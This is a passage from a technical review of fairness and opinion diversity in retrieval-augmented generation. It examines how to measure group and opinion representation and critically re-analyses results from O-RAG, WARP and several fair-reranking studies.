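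Agrawal and colleagues used coverage in their experiments instead of this measure, which would have been hard to calculate for small sets. When a system retrieves nothing from group D, Q_D is empty and the gap is undefined. Leaving out such groups would let a system improve its score by dropping the group it represents worst. Giving them the largest possible distance avoids that, but then the score mostly reflects whether any group is missing, which coverage already measures.

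W1 can be computed from a single document, but the result isn't very useful. Suppose group D's opinions split as in the earlier example, with 60% at +20 and 40% at −20, where ten random documents had an average W1 of about 4.8. One retrieved post puts the whole retrieved distribution at one end, so W1 is 16 if the post is at +20 and 24 if it is at −20. Because the measure takes the maximum across groups, the group with the fewest documents will usually determine the score. If group D's opinions split this way, the worst-group gap in the proportional 10/6/3/1 set can't be lower than 16, however well the retrieval works.

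It would help to pool the documents retrieved for many questions about the same subject and to set a minimum number of documents per group. An operator could then publish whether each group was missing, how many documents it had, and its opinion gap if there were enough documents to estimate one.

### Proportional or equal shares

Proportional shares make the most sense when the reader wants a picture of the whole forum, because they give every post the same chance of appearing, whoever wrote it. With equal shares in the four-group example, a post from group D would be ten times as likely to appear as one from group A. Equal shares also depend on how authors are divided into groups, as they do on how opinions are divided into categories.

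However, a proportional set may be too small to show anything about a small group. Group D would get one post in a set of 20, and often none in a set of ten. If a reader wants to know how the groups differ, five posts from each are more useful than one from group D and ten from group A. Proportional shares also reproduce the effects of whatever kept people from posting.

Ekstrand and colleagues faced this problem with Wikipedia. Matching the groups' shares of existing articles would reward systems for repeating Wikipedia's gaps, while equal shares would ignore real differences in relevance between groups. They compromised by averaging each group's share of the relevant articles with its share of the world population for regions, or with an equal share for gender. Averaging the forum's shares with equal shares would give targets of 37.5%, 27.5%, 20% and 15%. This is a reasonable compromise,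 but the data give no basis for weighting the two equally.

Survey researchers deal with the same conflict by interviewing extra people from small groups and then giving each of those answers less weight. A retrieval system could do the same. Suppose it retrieves five posts from each of four groups, and the fee is opposed in four of group D's posts but in only one from each of the other groups. Seven of the 20 posts, or 35%, then oppose the fee. Weighting the groups by their shares of the forum lowers that to 23%. The reader would see enough of group D's posts to understand its objections without overestimating how common they are. This works only if the software calculates the weighted figure or the language model applies the weights correctly.

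Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, tested what happens when software ignores groups. They used eight methods that summarise a collection by selecting 50 existing tweets, a task much like retrieval. In 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, women wrote 62%, and their share of the summaries ranged from 54% to 70%. In 488 tweets about the #MeToo movement, women wrote 56% and got between 40% and 68%. (A third collection, on the 2016 US election, was divided by which candidate a tweet favoured, so it measured opinions and not authors.)

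The researchers also checked that the two groups' tweets were similar in quality but expressed different views. For example, women were more critical of Claritin. These findings are a good reason to represent both groups, but they don't determine what share each should get. Dash and colleagues don't recommend one standard over the other.

They did apply a looser version of proportionality, borrowed from US rules on hiring. A group's selection rate is the number of its tweets selected divided by the number in the collection. The group suffers "adverse impact" if its rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. One Claritin summary included 35 of 2,505 tweets by women (1.40%) and 15 of 1,532 by men (0.98%). The men's rate was 70% of the women's, so the men were under-represented.

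By this rule, four of the eight Claritin summaries and seven of the eight #MeToo summaries were unfair to at least one group. Fifty tweets drawn at random from either collection would fail the same test nearly half the time, so the Claritin result is about what chance would produce. The #MeToo result is somewhat worse, but women were under-represented in five summaries and men in two. The study shows that selecting by content doesn't guarantee fair representation, but it is weak evidence that these methods consistently disadvantage one gender.

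The 80% rule is even less suitable for 20 documents, because changing a single post can turn a perfect result into a failure. Replacing one group C post with a group A post in the proportional set gives 11/6/2/1, and group C's selection rate falls to 61% of group A's.

### What readers notice

Readers may not find a summary fair just because it gives each author group a fair share. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) asked six people to judge summaries of 15 tweets, which ranged from balanced to completely one-sided. The participants saw only the text, with no information about the authors. For the election tweets, most called the balanced summaries very fair and the lopsided ones very unfair. For the #MeToo tweets, their judgements had no clear relation to the balance of men and women among the authors. Asked for their reasons, they mostly mentioned how well the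 summary represented the different opinions.

Shandilya and colleagues conclude that readers' idea of fairness depends on the context. A simpler possible explanation is that the readers were judging opinions both times. The election groups were pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral tweets, so balancing the groups also balanced the opinions. The readers had also just listed every opinion in the tweets, which would have drawn their attention to opinions.

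In a follow-up, the same six people rated how well each summary represented each opinion, and the researchers calculated how unequal those ratings were. For the eight #MeToo summaries, this inequality correlated at 0.94 with the share of readers who called a summary very unfair. Six readers and eight summaries are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that people notice missing opinions.

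The study can't help anyone choose between proportional and equal shares, because the researchers selected equal numbers of tweets from each group (to within one tweet), which made the two targets practically the same. The study also doesn't show that author groups are unimportant. Readers who can't tell who wrote what can't object to the absence of women, so an operator who relied on their complaints would never discover that women were missing.

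### Finding out who the authors are

Every measure here needs a group label for each document, and most text comes without one. The most direct way to get labels is to ask the writers. A forum could invite sellers to state their region and experience when they register, and they would know what they had disclosed. But many would leave the fields blank, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't.

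An alternative is to use existing records, such as a marketplace's data on its sellers' sales and joining dates, which should be more accurate than guesses. But records made for another purpose often have gaps. For the 2019 TREC test, assessors looked up authors' countries from the affiliations printed on their papers. They obtained country data for 2,823 of 5,620 papers, about half. Biega and colleagues say they don't know whether the missing labels were related to the groups they wanted to protect. They decided against gender labels because publishing them would have raised ethical and privacy problems.

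People can also infer an author's traits from a profile. Dash and colleagues had three annotators read the names and biographies of the accounts behind 3,982 #MeToo tweets, and kept a tweet only if all three were certain that its author was a man or a woman. That left 488 tweets, or 12%. The strict rule probably reduced errors, but people whose profiles make their gender obvious may tweet differently from others. Some of the discarded tweets came from organisations, which have no gender.

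Analysts must decide how to handle items with no group label. Ekstrand and colleagues ignored articles with no known group in one of their two tasks and treated "unknown" as a separate group in the other. Neither approach recovers the missing information. If 10 of 20 retrieved posts have no label and none of the other 10 comes from group D, group D's true share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

A language model can label everything, as one did for Agrawal and colleagues, who acknowledge that this step can introduce systematic bias and that they didn't fully audit it. One danger is circularity: if the model guesses that a seller is new because the post complains about fees, new sellers will appear in the data to complain about fees, whether or not they do.

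Even unbiased labeling mistakes greatly distort coverage. Suppose the model wrongly assigns 5% of other people's posts to group D. In a set of 20 posts with no author from group D, the chance that at least one gets the label anyway is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the group would then be counted as present.

An operator can estimate the error rates by asking a sample of authors about themselves, and use them to correct a group's share across many documents. With 5% errors in both directions, as in the earlier example about opinions, a true share of 5% appears as 9.5%, and the correction is

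$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{miss rate}} = \frac{0.095 - 0.05}{0.90} = 5\%.$$

The correction works for averages. It can't show which of the 20 posts in front of a language model has the wrong label.

Inference also reduces authors' privacy, since a model may work out something they chose not to reveal. Agrawal and colleagues used only broad categories and reported only totals, and they advise operators of live systems to get consent and avoid drawing conclusions about individuals. Combining traits makes it harder to avoid singling people out. "New sellers" may be thousands of people, but new sellers with high revenue in a small region may be one person, so a result for that group would reveal that person's opinion of the fee.

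## Does a wider range of opinions bring in a wider range of authors?

Retrieving a wider range of opinions can bring in a wider range of authors when groups of authors hold different opinions, as they often do. Suppose new sellers wrote 20% of a forum's posts about a fee, and half of all the posts support the fee while the other half criticize it. If new sellers wrote 10% of the supportive posts and 30% of the critical ones, a top ten of only supportive posts would include one by a new seller on average, while a top ten with five posts from each side would include two. If new sellers held the same opinions as everyone else, both sets would include two on average, so balancing the opinions would not add posts by new sellers.

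*Beyond Factual Grounding* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary index of forum posts with one rebuilt around the opinions in the posts. The rebuilt index returned a wider range of opinions but, unexpectedly, a narrower range of authors.

### How O-RAG prepares the documents

O-RAG (opinion-aware RAG) does all its extra processing before anyone asks a question. A language model reads each post and lists the subjects it discusses, using subjects from a registry of 98 where they fit. The registry has three levels, with broad subjects such as "Fees" containing narrower ones such as "Fulfillment Fees", and the model picks the narrowest match. For each subject, the model records the sentiment and its intensity, the emotions expressed, the effect on the seller's business, and whether the evidence is first-hand, second-hand or based on data.

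The system then splits the post into one document per subject. A seller might write that the new shipping rates are fair but the referral fee is ruinous. An ordinary index gives a short post like this a single embedding that blends the two subjects, and no single sentiment label would fit the post. O-RAG makes one document about shipping, labelled positive, and another about the fee, labelled strongly negative. It adds the labels to each document's text, along with traits of the author such as revenue band and tenure (how long the seller has been in business).

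However, the labelling prompt that Agrawal and colleagues print contains no request for author traits. That makes it hard to judge how accurate the author-trait labels are, and every result about authors depends on them.

When a question arrives, O-RAG still ranks documents by how well they match it and keeps the top k. No step compares the retrieved opinions, or their authors, with a target distribution. The paper does define what an ideal system would minimise:

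$$\text{total} = W_2(P,Q) + \alpha\,W_2(P,A) + \beta\,\max_g \Delta_g$$

P is the distribution of opinion in the collection, Q is the distribution in the retrieved documents, and A is the distribution a reader would infer from the finished answer. The coverage term is the distance from P to Q, and the fidelity term is the distance from P to A. "Coverage" here means closeness to the target, not whether each view appears at least once. The fairness term is the worst-group gap from the previous section. The weights α and β set how much fidelity and fairness count.

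Because the three terms are added together, a system can improve its total while treating one group worse. With β at 0.5, reducing the coverage distance by 2 outweighs increasing the worst-group gap by 3.

Agrawal and colleagues write that minimising this sum directly would take too much computation. O-RAG approximates only the coverage term, by changing what goes into the index. They asked people which answers they preferred, and for fairness they only counted author groups. The experiment therefore tests whether better-organised documents improve the representation of authors as a side effect.

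### More opinions, or more documents about the subject?

The main test used more than 10,000 documents from about 8,000 sellers on an e-commerce forum. For each of 48 questions, the researchers retrieved 20 documents from the ordinary index and 20 from O-RAG's by combining similarity and keyword search. They repeated the comparison on public reviews of three hotels in Las Vegas, Bangkok and Honolulu, each with 1,230 to 2,729 reviews.

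With O-RAG, W1 (the distance between the retrieved opinions and the collection's) was 18% lower on the forum and between 24% and 48% lower for the hotels. The forum result was statistically significant with 10, 40 and 60 documents, but not with 20. The standard deviation of the sentiment scores, which run from −30 to +30, rose by 26.8% on the forum, from 9.12 to 11.56. The share of retrieved documents that discussed the question's subject also rose, from 24.8% to 35.4%.

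That last change probably explains much of the increase in spread. The researchers coded business impact as 10, 20 or 30, and the standard deviation of such scores can't be much above 10, the value if half were 10 and half were 30. Yet the paper reports 10.55 for the ordinary index and 12.08 for O-RAG, so some documents must have had a score outside that range, most likely a 0 for not discussing the subject. Among on-topic documents alone, the figures were only 4.45 and 5.47.

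If off-topic documents also count as 0 for sentiment, replacing some of them with on-topic ones widens the spread, even if the opinions about the subject are no more varied than before. For a set in which a share p of the documents is on topic, and the on-topic scores have mean μ and standard deviation s, the overall standard deviation σ satisfies

$$\sigma^2 = p\,s^2 + p(1-p)\,\mu^2.$$

The ordinary index had an on-topic standard deviation of 14.29. Raising the on-topic share alone from 24.8% to 35.4% would increase the overall standard deviation from 9.12 to about 10.6. This 16% increase is more than half of the reported 26.8%. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over 48 questions, but the results for larger sets are consistent with it. O-RAG's top 40 had almost the same on-topic share (24.6%) as the ordinary index's top 20, and its overall standard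 deviation was only 6% higher, at 9.68.

Zeros would also explain why the spread fell with more documents. In the ordinary index, it fell from 10.10 with ten documents to 9.12 with 20, while the on-topic share fell from 32.7% to 24.8%. O-RAG's spread also fell, from 13.51 to 11.56, as its on-topic share declined. The researchers instead take the drop in the ordinary index as a sign that similarity search converges on similar opinions.

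W1 is open to the same problem. Thakur and colleagues, several of whom also worked on O-RAG, removed off-topic documents but otherwise kept the similarity ranking. This reduced W1 by 11.6% on seller forums and 45.7% on Yelp's hotel reviews, fairly close to O-RAG's improvement in each setting. The two studies used different subjects and hotel reviews, so we can't subtract one result from the other to find how much of O-RAG's improvement came from better balance. Still, most of it could come from relevance. Getting seven posts about the subject instead of five is useful to a reader, but it's different from finding opinions that the similarity ranking had placed too low.

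### The missing groups were in the off-topic documents

Coverage of author groups fell instead. The ordinary top 20 included 78.3% of the revenue bands on average, and O-RAG's included 68.1%. For tenure groups, the figure fell from 81.2% to 75.6%. Both declines were statistically significant. They were about the same size when the researchers turned off the keyword search, and with each of the three language models they tried as labellers.

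The researchers then counted only the documents that discussed the question's subject, and found that O-RAG covered more groups. They conclude that the ordinary index had seemed to cover a wide range of groups because it retrieved off-topic documents. One way to check this is to subtract on-topic coverage from total coverage, which gives the share of groups that appeared only in off-topic documents.

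| | Ordinary index | O-RAG | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue bands, all 20 documents | 78.3% | 68.1% | −10.2 |
| In on-topic documents | 42.9% | 47.0% | +4.1 |
| Only in off-topic documents | 35.4% | 21.1% | −14.3 |
| Tenure groups, all 20 documents | 81.2% | 75.6% | −5.6 |
| In on-topic documents | 40.5% | 53.3% | +12.8 |
| Only in off-topic documents | 40.7% | 22.3% | −18.4 |

The results support the first part of the explanation. All of the lost coverage came from groups whose only posts in the set were about other topics. Someone who asks what sellers think of coupons learns nothing from a large seller's post about shipping, so leaving that post out does the reader little harm, even if it lowers the coverage score.

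But the drop in off-topic documents, from about 15 per question to 13, is too small to explain the whole fall. In the ordinary index, those 15 documents supplied 62% of the revenue bands missing from the on-topic ones, while O-RAG's 13 supplied 40%. Going from ten documents to 20 in the ordinary index raised coverage of revenue bands by about 15 points, so losing two documents out of 15 should lower it by around three. O-RAG's off-topic documents must also have come from a narrower range of sellers.

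Splitting the posts may be the reason. If one seller's post about fees, shipping and coupons becomes three documents, that seller can take three of the 20 places. O-RAG's 20 documents covered about as many revenue bands as an estimated 12 documents from the ordinary index, based on how that index's coverage grew between ten and 20 documents. We would expect this if many of the 20 shared an author, but there could be other causes. For example, the author traits in each document's text might make similar sellers rank close together. The quickest way to check would be to count the different authors in each set, but Agrawal and colleagues don't report that number. If repeated authors are the problem, allowing each author only one place in the top 20 would fix it.

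### Five documents against seven

The rise in on-topic coverage does not by itself show that a wider range of opinions brings in a wider range of authors, because O-RAG also retrieved more on-topic documents. It retrieved 340 across the 48 questions, compared with 238, or about seven per question instead of five. More documents nearly always include more groups, whatever opinions they contain. In the ordinary index, coverage of revenue bands rose from 63.7% with ten documents to 90.5% with 60, even though the spread of opinion fell.

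Going from five documents to seven is about half a doubling. If coverage grew at the rate it did between 10 and 20 documents, the two extra documents alone would add about seven points for revenue bands and eight for tenure groups. The actual gains were 4.1 and 12.8 points, and the paper marks only the tenure gain as statistically significant. On this rough estimate, O-RAG's on-topic documents covered slightly fewer revenue bands than their number would predict, and somewhat more tenure groups. The estimate could easily be off by several points because it uses a growth rate from larger sets of mostly off-topic documents.

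A fair comparison would use the same number of on-topic documents from each index. Ecologists do this when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, and call it rarefaction. If a set has n on-topic documents, of which n_g come from group g, and there are G groups, then the expected coverage of m documents drawn at random from the set is

$$\frac1G\sum_{g}\left[1-\binom{n-n_g}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}\right].$$

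The fraction inside the brackets is the chance that the draw misses group g. Suppose O-RAG finds seven posts about a fee, with three from group A, two from B, and one each from C and D, so coverage is 100%. Five posts drawn at random from those seven would cover 85% of the groups on average. If the ordinary index found five posts that also covered 85% on average, the whole 15-point difference would come from the number of posts, and the two indexes would be equally good at finding different kinds of author.

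The researchers may already have the data for this. O-RAG's top ten contained about 4.9 on-topic documents per question, and the ordinary top 20 contained about 5.0, so they would only need to calculate on-topic coverage for those two sets. If O-RAG still covered more groups, its documents would come from a wider range of authors, and the number of on-topic documents would not fully explain the gain. Equal coverage would mean that O-RAG helps small groups only by finding more posts about the subject. That would still be useful, but any method that improved relevance would do the same, even one that ignored opinions. If O-RAG covered fewer groups, its larger number of on-topic documents would have hidden a narrower range of authors.

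Even that comparison wouldn't settle whether varied opinions bring in varied authors, because the two indexes would still differ in several ways. A direct test would repeatedly choose sets of the same size from one pool of on-topic posts, some sets with a wide range of opinions and others with a narrow range, then count the author groups in each set.

The hotel results have the same weakness on a larger scale. On-topic coverage of author groups rose by 12.5 to 29.4 percentage points, but the on-topic share of the retrieved reviews rose by 18.9 to 37.9 points, which is four to eight more relevant reviews per question in a set of 20.

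### Splitting the posts without labelling them

O-RAG both splits the posts and adds opinion labels to the text. To separate the effects of these two changes, Agrawal and colleagues also built an index of split posts without the labels. The table gives the standard deviation of sentiment with 20 documents.

| Labelling model | Ordinary index | Splitting only | Full O-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.12 | 13.1 | 11.56 |
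| Mistral Large | 6.53 | 7.37 | 8.11 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the main results, splitting alone raised the spread by 44%, and adding the labels reduced that gain. With Mistral Large, adding the labels increased the spread. An earlier version of the paper called opinion metadata "essential for surfacing varied perspectives", which is hard to reconcile with the Claude result. The labels did increase the number of different emotions in the retrieved posts with both models, from 7.8 to 8.9 with Claude and from 3.5 to 4.1 with Mistral.

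The ordinary index, shown in the first column, contains no labels, so it should return the same posts whichever model does the labelling. Yet the spread was 9.12 by Claude's labels and only 6.53 by Mistral's. The two models must have labelled the same posts differently, either in how strong the opinions were or in which posts were on topic. Since each model's labels are used both to build O-RAG's index and to measure its results, part of the disagreement between the rows may come from the measurement. Scoring all the retrieved sets with a third model, or with people, would separate differences in measurement from differences in retrieval.

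The paper doesn't report author coverage for splitting alone, so we can't tell whether splitting or the author traits in the text narrowed the range of authors. If splitting did, the system should limit how many documents come from one author. If the traits did, it could store them in a separate field, where the operator can still use them to count groups but they don't affect the similarity score.

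### Subjects chosen for disagreement

The researchers chose subjects on which opinion was divided. Thakur and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, describe it as dropping any subject where minority sentiment was below 10% or sentiment was too uniform, then taking the most mixed of the rest. This makes sense for a first test, because opinion has to be divided before a retriever can misrepresent the division. But it also means the results don't cover the rarest opinions, such as the 4% of hotel reviews that mention narrow lifts, and the improvement may be smaller on subjects where most people agree.

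The gains also varied with the type of question. O-RAG increased the spread of sentiment by 38.9% for questions about the effect on sellers' businesses, but by 6.2% for questions about their experiences, where the ordinary index had already returned the widest spread. An operator whose users mostly ask about experiences can therefore expect a smaller gain than the overall figure.

The forum dataset is private, so outsiders can't count its authors or run the equal-count comparison. The hotel reviews are public. They have no revenue bands, but anyone could use them to test whether author coverage still improves when both indexes return the same number of relevant reviews.

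## Can reranking restore the balance?

Unlike O-RAG, which changes how a system stores documents, reranking leaves the index as it is. The system retrieves more documents than it needs, and a second step picks the few that the language model will read.

A larger pool helps because a gap in similarity scores reduces a view's share most at the very top of the ranking. In the earlier example, where a view held by 20% of 1,000 reviewers scored half a standard deviation lower, the top ten contained 0.6 reviews with that view on average. Under the same assumptions, the top 200 would contain about 21. A reranker needs to pick only two of these to give the view a fifth of the ten places, but it has to recognise which reviews express the view.

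### Choosing documents that differ

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998, picks documents one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling the documents already picked. Chen and Choi give the rule as

$$\arg\max_{D_i \in R\setminus S}\Bigl[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(D_i,Q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{D_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}_2(D_i,D_j)\Bigr]$$

Q is the question, R is the pool, and S is the set of documents picked so far. Sim₁ measures how well a document matches the question, and Sim₂ measures how closely it resembles another document. When λ is 1, the rule reproduces the ordinary ranking, and lower values put more weight on variety.

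But two texts can differ in wording and agree in opinion. Suppose MMR has already picked "The rooms are quiet", λ is 0.5, and two candidates remain (the similarities are invented):

| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the picked review | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rooms are noisy" | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.025 |
| "Slept like a baby, not a sound all night" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

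MMR picks the second review, which repeats the first opinion in new words, and skips the complaint because it looks like a near-copy of the first review. This is a realistic risk, since Sparacino and colleagues found that embeddings capture the subject of a claim much better than the side a text takes.

Chen and Choi used MMR to reorder the top 100 passages for the BERDS questions. Full coverage rose in four of the eight combinations of retriever and collection, but the share of passages expressing any listed view fell in all eight. In query expansion, GPT-4 wrote possible viewpoints and the retriever then searched for each one. This raised coverage in six of the eight combinations but cut one retriever's coverage on the web snapshot by almost half.

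A determinantal point process (DPP) scores whole sets of documents. It arranges the similarities between the documents in a square table and gives the set a probability proportional to the table's determinant, which is zero if two documents are identical. For two documents with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so a pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19 and a pair with 0.2 scores 0.96. Developers can also scale each document's entries by its relevance, which favours sets that are both relevant and varied.

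A DPP has the same weakness as MMR if the similarities come from the texts. Thakur and colleagues computed them from sentiment labels instead, so that praise and complaints count as different however people word them. Even then, a DPP doesn't aim for any particular mix of opinions. If 90% of guests are happy and 10% are not, an even mixture is more varied than a proportional one. Thakur and colleagues add that variety stops being a useful guide after five to seven documents, once each step on the opinion scale is represented.

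### How WARP chooses

Thakur and colleagues propose WARP, a method that selects documents to match a target distribution, which by default is the collection's split of opinion on the subject. WARP relies on sentiment labels that a language model has assigned in advance.

The system first retrieves the 200 documents most similar to the question. It can then check whether any opinion is too scarce in that pool. Suppose 40% of all breakfast reviews are negative, but only 15% of those in the pool are. If the operator requires at least half the overall share, the pool falls short of the 20% it needs. The system then runs an extra search, such as "What are the biggest complaints about breakfast?", and adds on-topic reviews with the missing opinion. A simpler version looks further down the original ranking for on-topic reviews and takes those with the strongest opinions first.

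The last step builds the final set one document at a time. At each turn, the algorithm adds the remaining candidate that would give the set the lowest W1. If candidates tie, it adds the one with the highest similarity score.

This example uses a pool of five on-topic reviews and a target of 60% at +20 and 40% at −20. The last three columns show what W1 would be after adding each review at that turn.

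| Review | Opinion | Similarity | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | 0.82 | **16** | | |
| B | +20 | 0.80 | 16 | 16 | **2.7** |
| C | +10 | 0.78 | 18 | 13 | 4.7 |
| D | −20 | 0.71 | 24 | **4** | |
| E | −20 | 0.64 | 24 | 4 | 10.7 |

A and B tie for first place. With either one, 40% of the set would have to move 40 points, so W1 would be 0.4 × 40 = 16. The algorithm takes A because it has the higher similarity. Next, D and E would each make the set half positive and half negative. Only 10% of the set would then have to move 40 points, so W1 would be 4. The algorithm takes D, again because of its higher similarity. For third place, B would bring the set closest to 60% positive, at two-thirds.

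The final set is A, D and B, with a W1 of 2.7. An ordinary top three would be A, B and C, all positive, with a W1 of 12.7.

This version of the algorithm, the W1 Minimizer, considers only on-topic documents, so it works best when the pool has plenty of them. Thakur and colleagues recommend it when at least 85% of the selected documents are on topic.

For pools with few on-topic documents, they propose a second variant, W1-MMR, which considers all 200 candidates and gives each one the score

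$$\text{score}(d) = \lambda\,\mathrm{rel}(d) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\Delta W_1}{W_1^{\text{current}}}$$

Here rel(d) is the original retrieval score, and the fraction is the share of the current W1 that adding the document would remove. The formula has the same structure as MMR, with closeness to the target instead of variety.

The third variant, WassRank OT, fills all the places at once. With 20 places and a 60/40 target, it reserves 12 places for one opinion and eight for the other, then assigns documents to places so that the total penalty is as low as possible. The penalty combines low relevance with the distance between a document's opinion and the opinion its place is reserved for. Thakur and colleagues suggest this variant as a fallback for operators who don't want to tune λ for each collection.

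### What it achieved

Thakur and colleagues tested WARP on about 14,000 hotel reviews from Yelp, 13,000 car reviews and 8,000 posts from Amazon's seller forums. They chose 26 subjects, such as breakfast, resale value and coupons, and asked six questions about each, 156 in total. The table gives the average W1 for sets of 20 documents, without the extra searches, and the share of documents that discussed the subject.

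| Method | Yelp hotels | Cars | Seller forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 13.60 (40% on topic) | 13.33 (27%) | 10.33 (43%) |
| MMR | 8.67 (14%) | 9.64 (11%) | 10.31 (44%) |
| DPP on sentiment | 5.63 (79%) | 7.38 (69%) | 11.69 (41%) |
| W1 Minimizer | 2.76 (94%) | 4.14 (86%) | 8.84 (51%) |
| W1-MMR | 4.02 (19%) | 3.41 (22%) | 5.86 (45%) |
| WassRank OT | 2.52 (92%) | 3.87 (83%) | 5.71 (44%) |

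The variant that Thakur and colleagues recommend for each collection reduced W1 by 80% on Yelp, 69% on the car reviews and 43% on the forums. Looking further down the ranking for on-topic reviews reduced W1 on Yelp again, from 2.76 to 1.52. Reranking needs no retraining and nearly always took less than a third of a second. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five documents, because opinion on most subjects falls mainly on two or three of the seven steps.

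The car result slightly understates the gain from reranking because the two averages cover different subjects. The average W1 of 13.33 for ordinary ranking leaves out one of the ten subjects, vehicle size, whose published value is exactly 0, probably because the real value is missing. The average of 4.14 after reranking includes it. On the other nine subjects, W1 fell to about 3.7, a reduction of 72%.

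The forum result is much weaker because W1-MMR doesn't require documents to be on topic. Thakur and colleagues explain that on the forums it needs a large pool to find posts about other subjects that fill gaps in the distribution. A complaint about shipping can then stand in for a missing complaint about coupons. Only about nine of the 20 selected posts discussed the right subject, so a W1 of 5.86 doesn't mean the reader sees a balanced range of opinions on it. The Yelp results also show that W1 can be misleading without the on-topic share. W1-MMR scored 4.02 with about four relevant reviews out of 20, and plain MMR achieved a better W1 than the ordinary ranking while reducing the number of relevant reviews from eight to three.

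W1-MMR's advantage on the forums also depends on which questions are included. The paper's statistical tests cover only 24 of the 36 forum questions, on four of the six subjects. On those 24 questions, W1-MMR lowered W1 by an average of 1.8 points and the W1 Minimizer lowered it by 5.3, whereas in the main results W1-MMR lowered it more.

The same language model labelled the target and the retrieved documents, so Thakur and colleagues also checked the Yelp results against their target based on star ratings. That target is on average 2.88 points of W1 from the model-labelled one, so the W1 Minimizer's sets are at most 2.76 + 2.88 = 5.64 from it, and the ordinary sets are at least 13.60 − 2.88 = 10.72 from it. The reduction is therefore at least 47%, which makes it unlikely that a biased target produced the whole gain. The check is only partly independent because the retrieved reviews still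 carry the model's labels.

Thakur and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the sentiment labels. On Yelp, the W1 Minimizer still beat the ordinary ranking when half the labels were wrong. Some of its advantage comes from removing off-topic reviews, which helps even if the sentiment labels are useless.

### How much of the error was lost opinion?

Skipping off-topic reviews while keeping the similarity ranking cut W1 on Yelp by 45.7%, from 13.60 to 7.38. Choosing the reviews by opinion as well brought it down to 2.76. So about 57% of the total improvement came from removing irrelevant reviews, which an operator could do with a simple topic filter.

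The remaining 7.38 is too high to be due to chance, because a random draw of 20 on-topic reviews has an average W1 of at most about 5.4 on this scale, whatever the target. So the similarity ranking must have favoured some opinions over others among the relevant reviews.

Two of the six questions ask only for complaints or only for praise, so the retrieved reviews should differ from the overall split, but W1 still treats every departure from that split as an error. If 60% of reviews are at +20 and 40% are at −20, a set containing only complaints has a W1 of 24. Suppose the two one-sided questions averaged 14 and the other four averaged 4, which a random draw could easily produce. The overall average would be 7.3, almost exactly the published figure, without any minority opinion being underrepresented on a neutral question.

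WARP could make the answers to one-sided questions worse. It uses the same target for every question about a subject, so if 65% of reviews praise the breakfast, it targets 13 positive reviews out of 20 even when somebody asks for complaints. An operator would need to add a step that detects such questions and changes the target.

Thakur and colleagues don't publish results by question type or the direction of the error, so even these results don't show that the ranking favours the majority. They could check this with their existing labels by taking the two broad questions on each subject and comparing the majority's share of the on-topic results with its share of all the reviews on that subject.

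### Enforcing shares for groups

WARP doesn't measure author groups, and the way it breaks ties can put some of them at a disadvantage. W1 depends only on the opinion labels, so reviews with the same label always tie, and the algorithm picks the one with the highest similarity score. If a group's writing style lowers its scores, the group stays at a disadvantage among reviews with the same opinion. In the earlier example, guests from abroad wrote 10% of the hotel's reviews but only 2.6% of the top ten, because their reviews scored lower. Taking the six highest-scoring satisfied reviews and the four highest-scoring complaints would match the 60/40 split of opinion exactly, but the share from guests from abroad would still be 2.6%.

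Other rerankers control the shares of groups directly. In *Fair RAG*, Haque, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a Fair Greedy Reranker that keeps the mix of demographic groups close to a target in the top two results, the top three, and so on down the list. If the target is half and half, the order A, B, A, B is better than A, A, B, B, although both contain the same documents. They measured imbalance with a version of KL divergence that combines results for every list length. On a task of classifying people's occupations, their reranker had the lowest imbalance of the methods they compared, with both keyword and embedding search. They report that the full system, which also adjusts the language model's output, "largely" preserved accuracy.

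Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, compared four rankers on Wikipedia biographies of 2,400 women and 2,400 men. The questions asked for role models or influential people in various fields, and GPT-4o mini answered each one using five biographies. Tikoo's Representative Stochastic ranker picks biographies at random, with better matches more likely to be picked. After each pick, it calculates the women's share of exposure so far, giving earlier positions more weight, and adjusts the probabilities to bring that share towards 50%.

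| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | People correctly cited from the biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 77.9% |
| Forced-Exposure | 29.2% | 87.5% |
| Representative Stochastic | 52.3% | 61.0% |

The last ranker reached near-equal exposure, but the share of correct citations fell by more than 25 percentage points. Tikoo attributes this to less relevant biographies moving up the list. The plain stochastic ranker, which comes from *Towards Fair RAG*, did not help women because it aims to share exposure among individual documents of similar relevance, regardless of group.

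The Forced-Exposure ranker seems the better option because it more than doubled women's exposure without reducing citations, but it sometimes missed its target of filling about half of the five places with women. Two women would get 28% of the exposure even in the last two places, yet in at least one trial women got none. The table therefore doesn't show how a working version would affect citations.

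Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG*, found a similar loss of accuracy when they randomised retrieval without enforcing any shares. Their system used the records of similar patients to identify which of four procedures a patient had undergone, and the groups were made up of the patients described in the records. The model was right 80% of the time without retrieved records and 92% of the time with the five most similar records. The most random setting gave the patient groups more balanced exposure, but accuracy with five records fell to about 79%, no better than without retrieval.

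Retrieving more records without randomising was a gentler remedy in the same experiment. Going from five records to 100 reduced the gender imbalance from 0.32 to 0.22, while accuracy fell only from 92% to 90%. An imbalance of 0 means that each group's exposure matches its share of the collection. Retrieving that many suits a task where each record adds only the name of a procedure. A hundred full hotel reviews would give a model much more to read, but an operator could still try 40 instead of ten before building anything more complicated.

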